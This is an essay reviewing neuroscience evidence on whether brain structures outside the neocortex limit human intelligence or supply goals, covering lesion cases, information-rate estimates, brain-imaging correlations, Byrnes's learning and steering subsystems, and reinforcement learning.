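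Evidence of a causal role comes from patients with cerebellar damage. In *The Cerebellar Cognitive Affective Syndrome* (1998), Schmahmann and Janet Sherman examined 20 people with disease confined to the cerebellum. They found an overall decline in intellectual ability and problems with planning, abstract reasoning, working memory, fluent speech and spatial tasks. Some patients also became emotionally flat or behaved inappropriately.

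Thinking problems were most marked in patients with damage to the rear part of the cerebellum, which connects with the areas of the neocortex used for reasoning. Damage to the front part, which has more to do with movement, caused only minor problems. This difference is the best evidence that the patients didn't do badly on tests merely because they were clumsy or slow. The impairments were partial, as they are in people born without a cerebellum. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that early damage to the cerebellum causes worse and longer-lasting language problems than later damage, whereas the neocortex recovers better from early damage. So the cerebellum may do more to help a child acquire language than to help an adult use it.

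### H.M. and the hippocampus

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of a 27-year-old man's brain, along with the amygdala and some nearby cortex, to treat his epilepsy. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the patient, known as H.M., in *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957). When Milner tested him in 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. His IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, but he scored only 67 on a memory scale where the average, as with IQ, is about 100. He could keep a number in mind by repeating it to himself, but lost it when distracted.

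H.M.'s eight-point rise in IQ suggests that he could reason without much of his hippocampus. It is weaker evidence that the hippocampus had been holding back his neocortex, because the rise was small and he also had fewer seizures after the operation, which could easily have improved his concentration.

But an IQ test mostly measures what someone can do in about an hour with knowledge they already have. H.M. could not have learned a new science or kept track of a long investigation, because he would have forgotten each day's work. If intelligence includes building up knowledge over years, he had lost a large part of it. He could still learn some skills. Milner later found that he got better over several days at tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, although each day he did not remember having done it before.

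The hippocampus may also help people to imagine things that have not happened. In *Patients with Hippocampal Amnesia Cannot Imagine New Experiences*, Hassabis and colleagues (2007) asked patients to picture themselves in scenes such as lying on a beach. Most described fragments that did not fit together into a place. This matters for planning, since people often plan by picturing what would happen.

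### What remains without most of the neocortex

Rats, like MacLean's hamsters, can manage without a neocortex. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker reviewed similar experiments in *Consciousness without a Cerebral Cortex* (2007) and wrote that a casual observer might not notice anything wrong with a rat whose cortex had been removed soon after birth. Such rats groom, play, swim and defend themselves, and they do as well as other rats on some tests of learning.

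Merker also described children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. He spent a week with several of these children and their families. The children smiled and laughed, got upset, and seemed to prefer certain people, toys and tunes. Merker argued from this that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness without the cortex.

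Merker's interpretation is open to dispute. Many of the children keep some scraps of cortex, which he thought were too damaged to explain their behaviour, and parents or a sympathetic visitor may see more meaning in a smile than it has. The children are also severely disabled and do not learn to speak. If Merker is right, the parts of the brain outside the neocortex can support feeling and simple preferences, but nothing in his account suggests that they can support language, mathematics or planning on their own. Hawkins and Kurzweil are right at least that human reasoning depends heavily on the neocortex.

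C1 was born without half of her neocortex and had no cognitive or language problems, because the other half had taken over. Her case doesn't show that the left hemisphere does no thinking in other people. Similarly, if a patient reasons well despite damage to the thalamus or cerebellum, that doesn't prove that those parts do nothing in a healthy brain, since other parts may have taken over.

### Birds think without a neocortex

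Birds have no neocortex, yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools out of twigs, and scrub jays remember what food they hid, where they hid it and how long ago. They do this with the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. In birds, much of its tissue forms dense clusters instead of a six-layered sheet.

Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds Have Primate-Like Numbers of Neurons in the Forebrain*, counted the neurons of 28 bird species with the same method that produced the human figures. Parrots and songbirds had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A blue-and-yellow macaw had about 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium, more than the roughly 1.7 billion in the cortex of a rhesus monkey, which has a much larger brain. Neuron counts are an uncertain guide to intelligence, but these help explain how birds can be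 intelligent with such small brains.

Birds therefore support Koch's objection that Kurzweil underrates animals without a neocortex. But they don't show that intelligence is possible without the rest of the brain, because they also have basal ganglia, a thalamus, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. No known animal reasons with a pallium alone.

### Does neuroscience pay too much attention to the cortex?

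Josef Parvizi, a Stanford neurologist who also worked on the 2026 stimulation study, argued in *Corticocentric myopia* (2009) that neuroscientists were biased towards giving the cortex the most important role in thinking and the structures beneath it a minor role or none. He wrote that this bias stops them from seeing that "higher" functions may depend on "lower" structures.

Janacsek, Evans and colleagues (2022) make a broader case in *Subcortical Cognition*. They count at least 80 structures and substructures below the cortex, not including the cerebellum, and expect many of them to take part in thinking, partly because they all probably connect, directly or indirectly, with several areas of the neocortex. Evolution also often reuses old parts for new jobs. For example, the basal ganglia learn sequences of movements, and people may use the same machinery to learn grammar. The review collects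 evidence linking these structures to different kinds of thinking. Some studies even connect the hypothalamus, an unlikely candidate, with learning words.

The review shows that many structures outside the cortex take part in thinking, but it gives much less evidence about how much each one contributes. It combines studies of brain damage and stimulation with brain scans, and a scan can show that a structure is active during a task without showing that it is necessary. The researchers say that their search was not systematic. Some of the links are also fairly indirect. For instance, part of the evidence connecting the amygdala with mathematics concerns anxiety about mathematics. A person who panics when faced with an equation will probably do badly, but that doesn't mean the amygdala helps to solve it.

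Suzuki and colleagues propose an alternative to the usual account of how the whole brain works. That account treats the cortex as a hierarchy in which low areas detect simple features, such as edges, and pass their results to higher areas that recognise faces or choose actions. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, similarly uses many layers, each working on the output of the one before.

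Suzuki and colleagues accept that the hierarchy exists but point out that every cortical area, high or low, also connects directly with structures beneath the cortex. Their shallow brain hypothesis is that the cortex works in large part like a single wide layer, in which many areas send their results to lower structures in parallel. Their main example is eye movements. In the usual account, signals pass from the first visual area to the parietal cortex and then to an area in the frontal lobes that controls the eyes. But all three areas also send signals straight to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that directs the gaze, and each contributes something different.

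The anatomy behind this is solid, but *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks*, which develops a model of the larger theory, acknowledges that nobody has yet proved the theory by experiment or computation. The theory fits quick reactions such as eye movements better than long chains of reasoning, where slower exchanges between cortical areas may matter more.

Suzuki and colleagues also suggest that deep learning is probably missing essential principles that the brain uses. It may well be, but that would be a problem for AI only if there were no other way to get the same results. Part of their evidence is that two-layer networks can match deep ones on some standard tests. The test they name is recognizing handwritten digits, which is far too easy to show that shallow networks would be better at anything difficult.

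Evidence about human brains does not by itself show what intelligent machines need. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience*, an essay from the software research company Galois, objects to AI researchers' focus on the cortex and calls human intelligence "a property of the whole brain working in concert". But it concedes that this may not matter for building intelligent machines, because the engineers who replaced the horse with the car did not have to copy the horse's physiology. The analogy doesn't prove that intelligence is like transport in this respect.

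Working memory gives a more direct test, since researchers can check whether a machine without basal ganglia can do the same task. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024), Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, including Frank, who had helped build the 2006 model, tried this with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Their network had no gate and no separate memory store. It received a series of symbols, each assigned to one of two memory slots, with an instruction to store or ignore it. For each new symbol, the network had to indicate whether it matched the one currently in its slot.

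After training, the network the researchers studied most closely got every answer right on new examples. A transformer uses attention, which gives some earlier items more weight than others when it produces its next output. In the second of its two layers, this network gave about 87% of its attention to items it had to store and 0.4% to items it had to ignore. When the researchers changed the network's internal record of an item from "store" to "ignore", its attention moved away from that item in every case. Across a larger set of networks, those that had learned something more like a gate tended to perform better.

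So the network needed something to do the gate's job, but it didn't need basal ganglia, and the researchers didn't have to build the gate in. This counts against the simplest version of the separability claim, that an engineer can copy the neocortex and ignore the rest, because a machine still has to do the work that the other parts do for people. It supports a weaker version, that the machine can do that work by other means. But the evidence comes from a tiny network trained on six million examples of one artificial task, and a transformer can use all of its earlier input, which no human working memory can do. Other contributions from outside the neocortex may be harder to replace. H.M.'s case suggests that any machine meant to build up knowledge over years will need a way to keep what it learns, but it doesn't show that the machine will need a hippocampus.

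## Does anything outside the neocortex set the ceiling on human intelligence?

No experiment has shown that anything outside the neocortex sets the ceiling on human intelligence. Researchers looking for bottlenecks in human thinking mostly find them in the frontal and parietal neocortex. The best evidence for a limit elsewhere involves the putamen, part of the basal ganglia, and even that limit seems to lie in the putamen's communication with the neocortex.

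### How to tell a bottleneck from a necessary part

Extra capacity at a bottleneck makes the whole process faster, which isn't true of every necessary part. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster. Suppose a task has several stages that happen one after another. One stage takes a share *p* of the total time, and someone makes that stage *s* times faster. The task then takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its old time, so:

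total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose passing signals through the thalamus takes 20% of the time a person needs to solve a problem, and an implant makes this stage ten times faster. With *p* = 0.2 and *s* = 10, the speed-up is 1 / (0.8 + 0.02), or about 1.22. Even an instantaneous thalamus would give only 1.25, because the other 80% of the work would take as long as before. If the thalamus took 90% of the time, the same implant would make the person more than five times faster.

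The 20% is made up. Nobody has measured what share of the time any part of the brain takes while a person solves a hard problem. Studies of brain damage can't show this, because losing a necessary part looks the same whether that part normally took 2% of the time or 90%.

The formula also assumes that the stages run one after another. If they all run at once, as on an assembly line, the slowest stage sets the rate of output, and speeding up any other stage doesn't raise it. And the formula covers only time, so it applies to someone who needs two hours instead of one to follow a proof. Someone who could never follow it has reached a different kind of limit, which a faster brain might not remove.

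Researchers can rarely increase the capacity of a single processing stage in a human brain, so they usually look for a stage where work piles up while earlier stages run without delay. That stage is a good candidate for the bottleneck.

### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) try to measure the capacity of the whole system. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, and Meister explained the rate to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, as the number of such choices a person can make in a second.

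Their main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. They count five characters to a word. Each character of English carries only about 1 bit, because a reader can often guess the next letter. So the rate is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second. The average person types 51 words a minute, according to Zimmer (2024) in The New York Times, which works out at about 4 bits a second.

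Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many other activities, including these:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (average of 17 languages) | 39 |
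| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Ten bits a second is therefore an approximate figure for a range from about 5 to 50. Zheng and Meister say that the figure for speech is too high because it includes much of the redundancy of language. But the spread hardly matters for their puzzle, which is that the light-sensitive cells in one eye can send about a billion bits a second, roughly 100 million times as much as the brain uses.

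Zheng and Meister reject the idea that neurons are too noisy or unreliable to do better, since a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second. They attribute much of the gap to the difference between parallel and serial work. The eye and the visual cortex process every part of a scene at once, but people follow one conversation at a party, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. They suggest that this goes back to early animals whose nervous systems steered them towards food by smell. An animal can only swim in one direction at a time, so it needed to make only one decision at a time, and human thinking may have inherited this limit.

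That is a guess about history, and it doesn't identify the narrow stage. Zheng and Meister say nobody has yet convincingly proposed what that stage is. A lack of neurons seems unlikely to be what makes it narrow. One simulated circuit of only 2,000 neurons makes simple decisions much as monkeys do, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex.

Zheng and Meister distinguish a fast "outer" brain, which handles the senses and muscles, from a slow "inner" brain, which makes decisions. The neocortex is on both sides of this division, so it isn't the same as the division between the older brain and the neocortex. The visual cortex is on the fast side and the prefrontal cortex is on the slow side, though they have much the same cell types and circuits. Zheng and Meister mention one further bottleneck outside the neocortex, the superior colliculus, which reduces the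 signals from the eyes to a map of things worth looking at. It can't limit all thought, because most visual information reaches the cortex through the thalamus instead, and a person can think with closed eyes.

Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in high data rates, disputes the estimate. It counts 14 groups of joints, allows each group only 10 positions, and samples them 10 times a second. Specifying one of 10 positions takes about 3.3 bits, so describing a person's posture takes 14 × 3.3 × 10, or about 465 bits a second.

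This calculation treats every joint as free to take any position at any moment, although a walking person's joints move together predictably. It also counts movements that nobody chose. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a preprint, explains that the 10 bits cover only differences that change the result of a task. If a typist hits a key slightly harder or blinks between letters, the text stays the same, so neither counts. Paradromics is right that much of what a body does falls outside the measure, and Zheng and Meister accept that they could not easily apply it to dancing. This is a reason to doubt that 10 bits a second describes all behaviour, but a weaker reason to doubt it as a figure for deliberate choices.

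A bigger problem for the question of intelligence is that bits measure how many possibilities a person chooses between, which has little to do with how good the choice is. A typist copying out a brilliant proof works at 10 bits a second, while the mathematician who spent a year finding it produced the same text at a tiny fraction of that rate. So even if the estimate is exactly right, it shows that people are slow without showing a limit on what they can understand.

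### Musk's bandwidth problem

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, thinks slow communication with computers holds people back. He describes a person as three layers: a limbic system that supplies drives and feelings, a cortex that plans and thinks, and a digital layer of phones and computers. The limbic system and cortex exchange signals quickly inside the skull, but the digital layer has to communicate with them through eyes, ears and fingers. In a 2018 remark that Zheng and Meister quote, Musk called this "a bandwidth problem". He said Neuralink's purpose was to build a faster link so that people could live in symbiosis with AI.

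Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a long popular explanation of Neuralink's aims, retells MacLean's story of three brains in one skull. Musk's argument doesn't depend on that story. He describes a bottleneck between the person and the computer, and he would have the same complaint even if the older brain worked perfectly well with the neocortex. His argument is about the body's limits and doesn't support the claim that the limbic system limits the cortex.

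Slow fingers don't seem to be the main problem, because people do only a little better at tasks that don't need them. A comfortable pace for a talk is 160 words a minute, or about 13 bits a second. Blindfolded Rubik's cube contests are a better test because they separate looking from moving. One record solve took 12.78 seconds, and the competitor spent about 5.5 of them studying the cube and the rest turning it. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. His perception was about as slow as his hand movements, which were extremely fast for a person.

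Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes it used, so he could use a telephone instead. This seems slightly too pessimistic, since their own table shows that people read several times faster than they type. A perfect output device might make some tasks three or four times faster. But Amdahl's law applies here too. A programmer who spends a fifth of the day typing and the rest thinking would work about 22% faster with a link ten times as fast as a keyboard.

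In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk says that Neuralink's first patient reached about 1 bit a second with only 10 to 15% of the electrodes working, and that the company might reach a megabit a second in five years, 100,000 times the rate of an expert typist. An implant could perhaps record that much data, but it would be useful only if the person could make decisions at that rate. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* similarly argues that the rate at which people form the next decision may improve more slowly than the equipment does. Even Paradromics thinks that the contrast between fast bodies and slow minds undermines the idea that better input and output could let people transcend human limits.

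Many paralysed people have lost the ordinary ways of communicating. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decodes intended speech at up to 62 words a minute, which is half the speed of an expert typist but a large improvement for someone who can't speak or type. The implant restores a channel that healthy people already have, so its success wouldn't show that they need a faster one.

### Where two tasks have to wait

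Psychologists can make one task wait for another by giving people two quick tasks at almost the same time, such as pressing a key that depends on a colour and looking in a direction that depends on a sound. People respond to both at normal speed if the signals are a second or more apart. If the gap is only a fraction of a second, the second response is late, even when the tasks use different senses and different muscles. People can see and hear at once and can move their eyes and hands at once, so the delay seems to arise in between, when they choose what to do.

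*The Bottleneck of Central Processing* (2005) describes a related way to find the bottleneck. Mariano Sigman and Stanislas Dehaene made a number-comparison task harder and measured how response times varied. They predicted that the stage between perception and movement would account for much of the variation, and the results agreed.

Response times don't show where in the brain this happens. In 2006 Dux and colleagues scanned people doing two tasks with the signals either 300 or 1,560 milliseconds apart. They found areas in the frontal lobes whose activity changed with the delay, according to the summary in *Dissociated modulations of multivoxel activation patterns*. In *A Unified attentional bottleneck in the human brain* (2011), Tombu, Asplund and colleagues found that the areas involved in choosing a response also became active when people only had to take in something they saw. The same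 limit may therefore affect both perceiving things and choosing how to respond.

In *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, Yue, Newton and Marois (2025) scanned the brain about every 0.2 seconds. Ordinary brain scanning takes a picture about every two seconds, which is too slow to track one task following another. The 26 volunteers learned to respond to each of eight sounds with a different eye movement and to each of eight colours with a different finger. When the second signal came 300 milliseconds after the first, the second response took 1.6 seconds instead of 1.1, while the first was only 32 milliseconds slower.

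Activity in the early sensory areas for the two tasks largely overlapped. In a network of frontal and parietal areas, activity for the second task was delayed until after activity for the first. The researchers call this the multiple-demand network because it is active during almost any difficult task, and they conclude that it forms the bottleneck together with the areas that control the eyes and hands. Some areas beneath the cortex were active during both tasks, but none showed the same timing. All the areas that did are in the neocortex, which counts against the limit claim, at least for this kind of limit.

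However, an area that works longer during a delay hasn't necessarily caused it. The frontal areas might be coordinating the tasks while the bottleneck is somewhere else. Szameitat, Vanloo and Müller (2016), in *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance*, found that part of the prefrontal cortex responds to a bottleneck in choosing an answer and also to a later one in starting the movement. That fits a coordinating role at least as well as it fits the idea of a single bottleneck. The limit isn't absolute either. *Concurrent brain responses to separate auditory and visual targets* points to remarkable cases in which people do two very different things at once, and suggests that the frontal and parietal areas may sometimes handle both.

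The best case for including a part outside the neocortex comes from a study of practice. Garner and Dux (2015), in *Training conquers multitasking costs by dividing task representations in the frontoparietal-subcortical system*, scanned 100 people before and after three practice sessions. Half practised responding to a shape and a tone together, while the others searched for a letter T among rotated Ls. The patterns of brain activity for the shape and the tone became more distinct only in the first group, according to the University of Queensland (2015), where the researchers worked, and the people whose patterns separated most also improved most at doing both tasks. Three areas predicted the improvement. Two are in the neocortex, one in the frontal lobe and one in the parietal lobe, and the third is the putamen, which is outside the neocortex.

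Garner, Garrido and Dux (2020), in *Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity*, reused the scans of 98 of these people to study how the three areas influenced one another. They compared 63 models of the network. Models in which multitasking changed the signals between the putamen and the cortex explained the data better than models in which it changed only the signals within the cortex. Practice seemed to help by changing the signals between the putamen and the frontal area, the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare actions.

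Of these studies, this one comes closest to widening one stage and seeing the whole system improve. It also fits the models in which the basal ganglia act as a gate. But the method can compare only the networks researchers give it, and Garner and colleagues acknowledge that a fourth area could have driven the changes. Yue and colleagues' scans don't support a queue inside the putamen, though a link between two areas could be congested without either area staying busy longer. If Garner and colleagues are right, the limit claim is partly true of doing two things at once, because part of the bottleneck lies outside the neocortex. But responding faster to a shape and a tone is very different from understanding something that was previously too hard.

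A wider channel might also make people worse at learning new tasks. *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap* describes a theory in which people learn new tasks quickly because the brain reuses what it learned from similar ones. Tasks that share the same machinery then interfere with each other, so people have to do them one at a time. Separating the tasks would make multitasking easier, but it might make it harder to apply an old skill to a new problem, which most people would count as part of intelligence.

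### Brain size and test scores

Another approach is to look for brain features that go with high scores on intelligence tests. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (2019), Cox, Ritchie and colleagues used data from 29,004 people aged 44 to 81, of whom 18,426 had a brain scan and at least one test score. They combined tests of reasoning, speed and switching between tasks into one measure of general intelligence, *g*, which represents what the tests have in common.

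The correlation between *g* and total brain volume was 0.276, after corrections for age and sex. This is a modest relationship, accounting for about 8% of the differences in *g* between people. On the IQ scale, a person whose brain is larger than about 84% of other people's would score about 4 points above average.

The volume of the thalamus correlated surprisingly well with *g*, at about 0.25. This was higher than the correlation for any other structure beneath the cortex or any single area of the cortex. The strongest cortical correlations, in frontal areas, were 0.17 to 0.22. Cox and colleagues also predicted *g* from the volumes of all the cortical areas and, separately, from those of seven pairs of structures beneath the cortex. When they tested the two sets of predictions on people scanned in a different city, each correlated with *g* at about 0.25.

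These numbers are consistent with the thalamus being a bottleneck, but they don't show that it is one. People whose whole brain is larger tend to have a larger thalamus too. Good health could also preserve both the thalamus and test scores in older people, and the study's participants were mostly in their fifties, sixties and seventies. Several measures of brain tissue together explained 13.6% of the differences in *g* among the older half but only 5.4% among the younger half, so some of the relationship may reflect how well people have aged. Cox and colleagues say that their results can't separate the regions that intelligence requires from those that it doesn't.

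A bottleneck should also leave a more specific pattern than a correlation. If a small thalamus limited what the cortex could do, extra cortex would help people with a large thalamus much more than people with a small one. Cox and colleagues estimated how much each structure added to the prediction of intelligence when the others were included, and the thalamus and putamen were among the larger contributors. But that calculation adds up separate contributions, so it doesn't test whether one structure limits the benefit of another.

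Sex differences are another reason not to treat brain size as a ceiling on intelligence. Men's brains are on average about 1.4 standard deviations larger than women's, a very large difference, yet Cox and colleagues cite several studies that found little or no difference in average intelligence. Something other than volume, such as how densely the neurons connect, must make up for the difference in size.

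Cox and colleagues found that people with a larger amygdala tended to score very slightly higher on intelligence tests, with correlations of 0.06 and 0.08 for the two sides of the brain. Every other structure they measured beneath the cortex also had a positive correlation. If the older parts of the brain interfere with thinking, and a large amygdala means more fear and distraction, people with large ones might be expected to score lower. The results don't support that idea, but they are weak evidence against it because the size of a structure is a poor guide to how much it interferes.

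### People without an amygdala

Patients who have lost the amygdala offer a more direct test. The best known is S.M., an American woman with a rare genetic disease that destroyed her amygdala on both sides. She shows very little fear, even of things that frighten almost everyone, but researchers have found that her intelligence is in the normal range. If fear were keeping the neocortex well below its potential, she might be unusually good at reasoning.

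S.M.'s normal score doesn't rule out a small benefit from losing the amygdala, because nobody knows how she would have scored with a healthy one. The disease may also have affected other parts of her brain. H.M., who lost the amygdala along with much of the hippocampus, scored slightly higher after his operation, but having fewer seizures could explain that just as well as losing either structure.

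Losing the amygdala also leaves much of the supposed interference in place. S.M. still gets hungry and tired, because other parts of the brain produce hunger and fatigue. A better test would compare the same people, equally motivated both times, before and after a change that weakened a drive and did nothing else.

The interference reading is partly true of everyday performance. A frightened student may do badly in an exam and do better after learning to relax, but that only returns her to what she could already do on a good day. To show that the older brain sets the ceiling, researchers would have to find people whose best work improved after they lost their fear or hunger, and neither S.M. nor H.M. is a convincing example.

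### Energy, delay and the size of the skull

Some limits on brains don't depend on whether a part is old or new. Energy is the most obvious, given how much of the body's supply the brain uses, but the laws of physics would allow far more thinking for the same power. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026), a preprint, calculates the least energy needed to change one bit at body temperature. At that minimum, a brain running on 20 watts could change about 78 billion bits per neuron every second. Zheng and Meister put a typical neuron in the cortex at around 10 bits a second. That is billions of times below the theoretical maximum, so the energy limit comes from how cells work, how much an animal can eat and how well it can get rid of heat.

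Signals also take time to travel. In the thinnest fibres they move at about a metre a second, so crossing 10 centimetres of brain takes a tenth of a second. Thicker fibres are faster, but doubling the speed requires a fibre about four times as wide, which would use about four times the energy and take up sixteen times the space. Insulation around the fibre speeds up signals a great deal, but it needs space too.

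The skull limits the space available to the brain, and a baby's skull has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The brain does most of its growing after birth, so the pelvis limits the adult brain's size only indirectly. Some researchers think a mother's energy supply matters more than her pelvis in determining when pregnancy ends.

Even if space were the main limit on intelligence, the older parts of the brain take up too little of it to hold the neocortex back much. The neocortex already makes up most of the human brain. Even if a person could survive having everything else replaced with neocortex, their neocortex would be only about a fifth to a third larger. Because volume is only loosely related to test scores, an increase of that size would be unlikely to raise intelligence dramatically.

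These limits also depend on one another. Signals have to travel farther in a larger brain, so it needs thicker fibres to keep them on time, and those fibres take up more space and use more energy. Evolution may have pushed against several limits at once until none was much tighter than the others. In that case, removing any one limit, inside or outside the neocortex, would bring only a modest gain before another limit prevented further improvement.

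## Do goals come from the older brain, and would a machine without it have any?

Human goals probably start largely in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A machine with no counterpart to either could still have goals, because engineers train machines to achieve things. Hawkins thinks a machine modelled on the neocortex alone would want nothing and therefore could not turn against humanity. The first claim is probably right, but such a machine would also do nothing, and Hawkins accepts that a useful one needs goals from another source.

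### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part has to learn its job from scratch. The learning subsystem produces nothing useful at birth and improves with experience. It builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on circuits that evolution shaped. It produces reflexes and sends the learning subsystem signals that determine what the animal learns. An essay in Asterisk magazine compares the learning subsystem to an artificial neural network that starts with random settings, and the steering subsystem to a teacher inside the same brain. Squirrels and people have learning subsystems with much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other because their steering subsystems reward different things.

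This division differs from the one between the neocortex and the older brain:

| Part of the brain | Hawkins | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | New | Learning |
| Hippocampus | Old | Learning |
| Striatum (the input side of the basal ganglia) | Old | Learning |
| Cerebellum | Old | Learning |
| Thalamus | Old | Partly learning |
| Hypothalamus | Old | Steering |
| Brainstem | Old | Steering |

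Byrnes puts more than 90% of the brain's volume in the learning subsystem. The cortex and cerebellum alone have about 99% of the neurons, so the steering subsystem has at most about 1%. An engineer who copied only the learning subsystem would still copy much more than the neocortex, including the parts that help people form memories and choose what to keep in mind.

The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing. A mouse runs from a dark shape that grows larger overhead, because the shape may be a hawk. Its visual cortex might learn to recognise such shapes, but the mouse's genes can't specify which neurons will learn this, so they can't connect those neurons to the muscles for running. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can respond to such threats without learning.

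It's harder to explain how inborn circuits could respond to learned ideas. In the Asterisk essay's example, a scientist makes a mistake in front of a colleague he admires and feels ashamed, but no inborn circuit can recognise a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Babies laugh when someone tickles them, perhaps because an inborn circuit detects slight signs of danger without a serious threat. A Thought Assessor would learn which patterns of brain activity come before a laugh. Years later, a joke could produce a similar pattern, and the person would laugh without being touched. The essay is enthusiastic about the theory but says its details are far from validated.

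If Byrnes is right, noble motives come from the same place as base ones. A central claim of his *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* is that the hypothalamus and brainstem ultimately ground all human motivation, including the wish to help others. Hawkins's book describes how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. But if the neocortex only models the world, as Hawkins also says, it has no motives that could conflict with the old brain's. On Byrnes's account, when a student ignores her hunger to finish a proof, both of the conflicting drives come from the steering subsystem, and removing it would end both.

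Laplane's patients could solve problems that other people set them but did little unprompted. This is a serious problem for the idea that the older brain limits people by interfering, and it fits better with the idea that the older parts set goals without affecting ability. The patients look something like people whose goal-setting has been weakened. However, their damage was mainly in the globus pallidus, not in the hypothalamus or brainstem, where Byrnes expects most drives to start.

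### Few cell types in large numbers, or many in small ones

Chen and Macosko use the mouse-brain atlases to argue for the same division. To make these atlases, researchers recorded which genes were active in each of millions of cells, grouped cells with similar activity into thousands of types, and located each type in the brain. The striatum and hippocampus, like the cortex and cerebellum, each mostly repeat the same types throughout, whereas most small areas of the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own.

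Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law: the number of cell types in a region grows in proportion to *N*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *N* is the number of neurons. In learning regions *k* is less than 1, and in steering regions it is more than 1. A region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many types if *k* were 0.5, and about 250 times as many if *k* were 1.2.

Their explanation is that a learning region gets its content from experience, so the same kinds of cell can handle faces, music or algebra. Evolution can therefore enlarge such a region much as engineers enlarge an artificial network, without rewriting its code. This would also explain how the cortex of human ancestors could double in size relative to that of chimpanzees in only six million years. They compare the specialised circuits for inborn behaviour to a company's tax software, in which a programmer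 has to write out each special case.

Chen and Macosko posted their review in February 2026, before any peer review. It is not independent support for Byrnes, because they credit him with the idea of the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing. But the atlases are independent of him, and they fit his account.

But the cell types are better evidence that evolution built many specialised circuits than that those circuits give the cortex its goals. The retina also has dozens of distinct cell types in precise circuits, as Chen and Macosko point out, and it supplies no drives. Circuits for swallowing, breathing and moving the eyes could account for much of the variety of cell types in the brainstem, even if the cortex got its goals from somewhere else.

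The thalamus also doesn't fit neatly into the division. Chen and Macosko list it among the regions with the greatest variety of cells but put it in neither subsystem, while Byrnes counts parts of it in the learning subsystem. Neither subsystem is purely learned or purely inborn. Genes set up the learning regions and tune them differently, which may be why the visual map in the ferrets' rewired auditory cortex was less orderly than a normal one. The steering regions change too, for example at puberty or when an animal gains body fat or social rank. Chen and Macosko reply that such changes adjust the strength of existing drives, which is different from learning something new. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the boundary less sharp than the names "learning" and "steering" suggest.

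Stimulation experiments give more direct evidence about drives. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which activating particular groups of cells made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous, and cases in which electrical current in the midbrain or hypothalamus made people feel despair, shame or extreme generosity. The human cases suggest that complex feelings depend partly on the steering regions, though the feelings may start elsewhere, because a current can also affect fibres passing through those regions.

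Curiosity is harder to locate. If people enjoy learning because it makes their predictions more accurate, the relevant information is in the cortex, and the brainstem may only turn it into a reward. Byrnes admits that assigning such a circuit to one side or the other is somewhat arbitrary, though he thinks the examples he has seen usually fit better with the hypothalamus and brainstem.

### How a reward trains a learner

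Reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by reward, makes the division of labour more precise. The learner keeps an estimate of how much reward it can expect from each situation, called the situation's value. After every step, it compares what happened with what it had expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation before the step and s′ is the situation after it. V(s) and V(s′) are the learner's estimates of the values of those situations, and r is the reward it received during the step. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the prediction error.

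Suppose a rat in a maze expects 5 units of reward from where it is. It turns a corner and finds a crumb worth 1 unit. It can also smell cheese, so it now expects 6 units from its new position. With a discount of 0.9:

δ = 1 + (0.9 × 6) − 5 = 1.4

The error is positive because the step went better than the rat had expected, so the rat raises its estimate for the old position and becomes more likely to turn that corner again. If the rat adjusts its estimate by a tenth of each error, the estimate rises from 5 to 5.14. Without the crumb, δ would be 0.4, which is still positive because the smell of cheese improved the rat's prospects. If there were no crumb and the new position were worth only 4, δ would be −1.4, and the rat would lower its estimate.

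Some dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much like δ. In monkeys, they fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, the neurons fire when the light appears instead. If the juice then doesn't arrive, they fire less than usual. The same signal trains the gate in O'Reilly and Frank's model of working memory.

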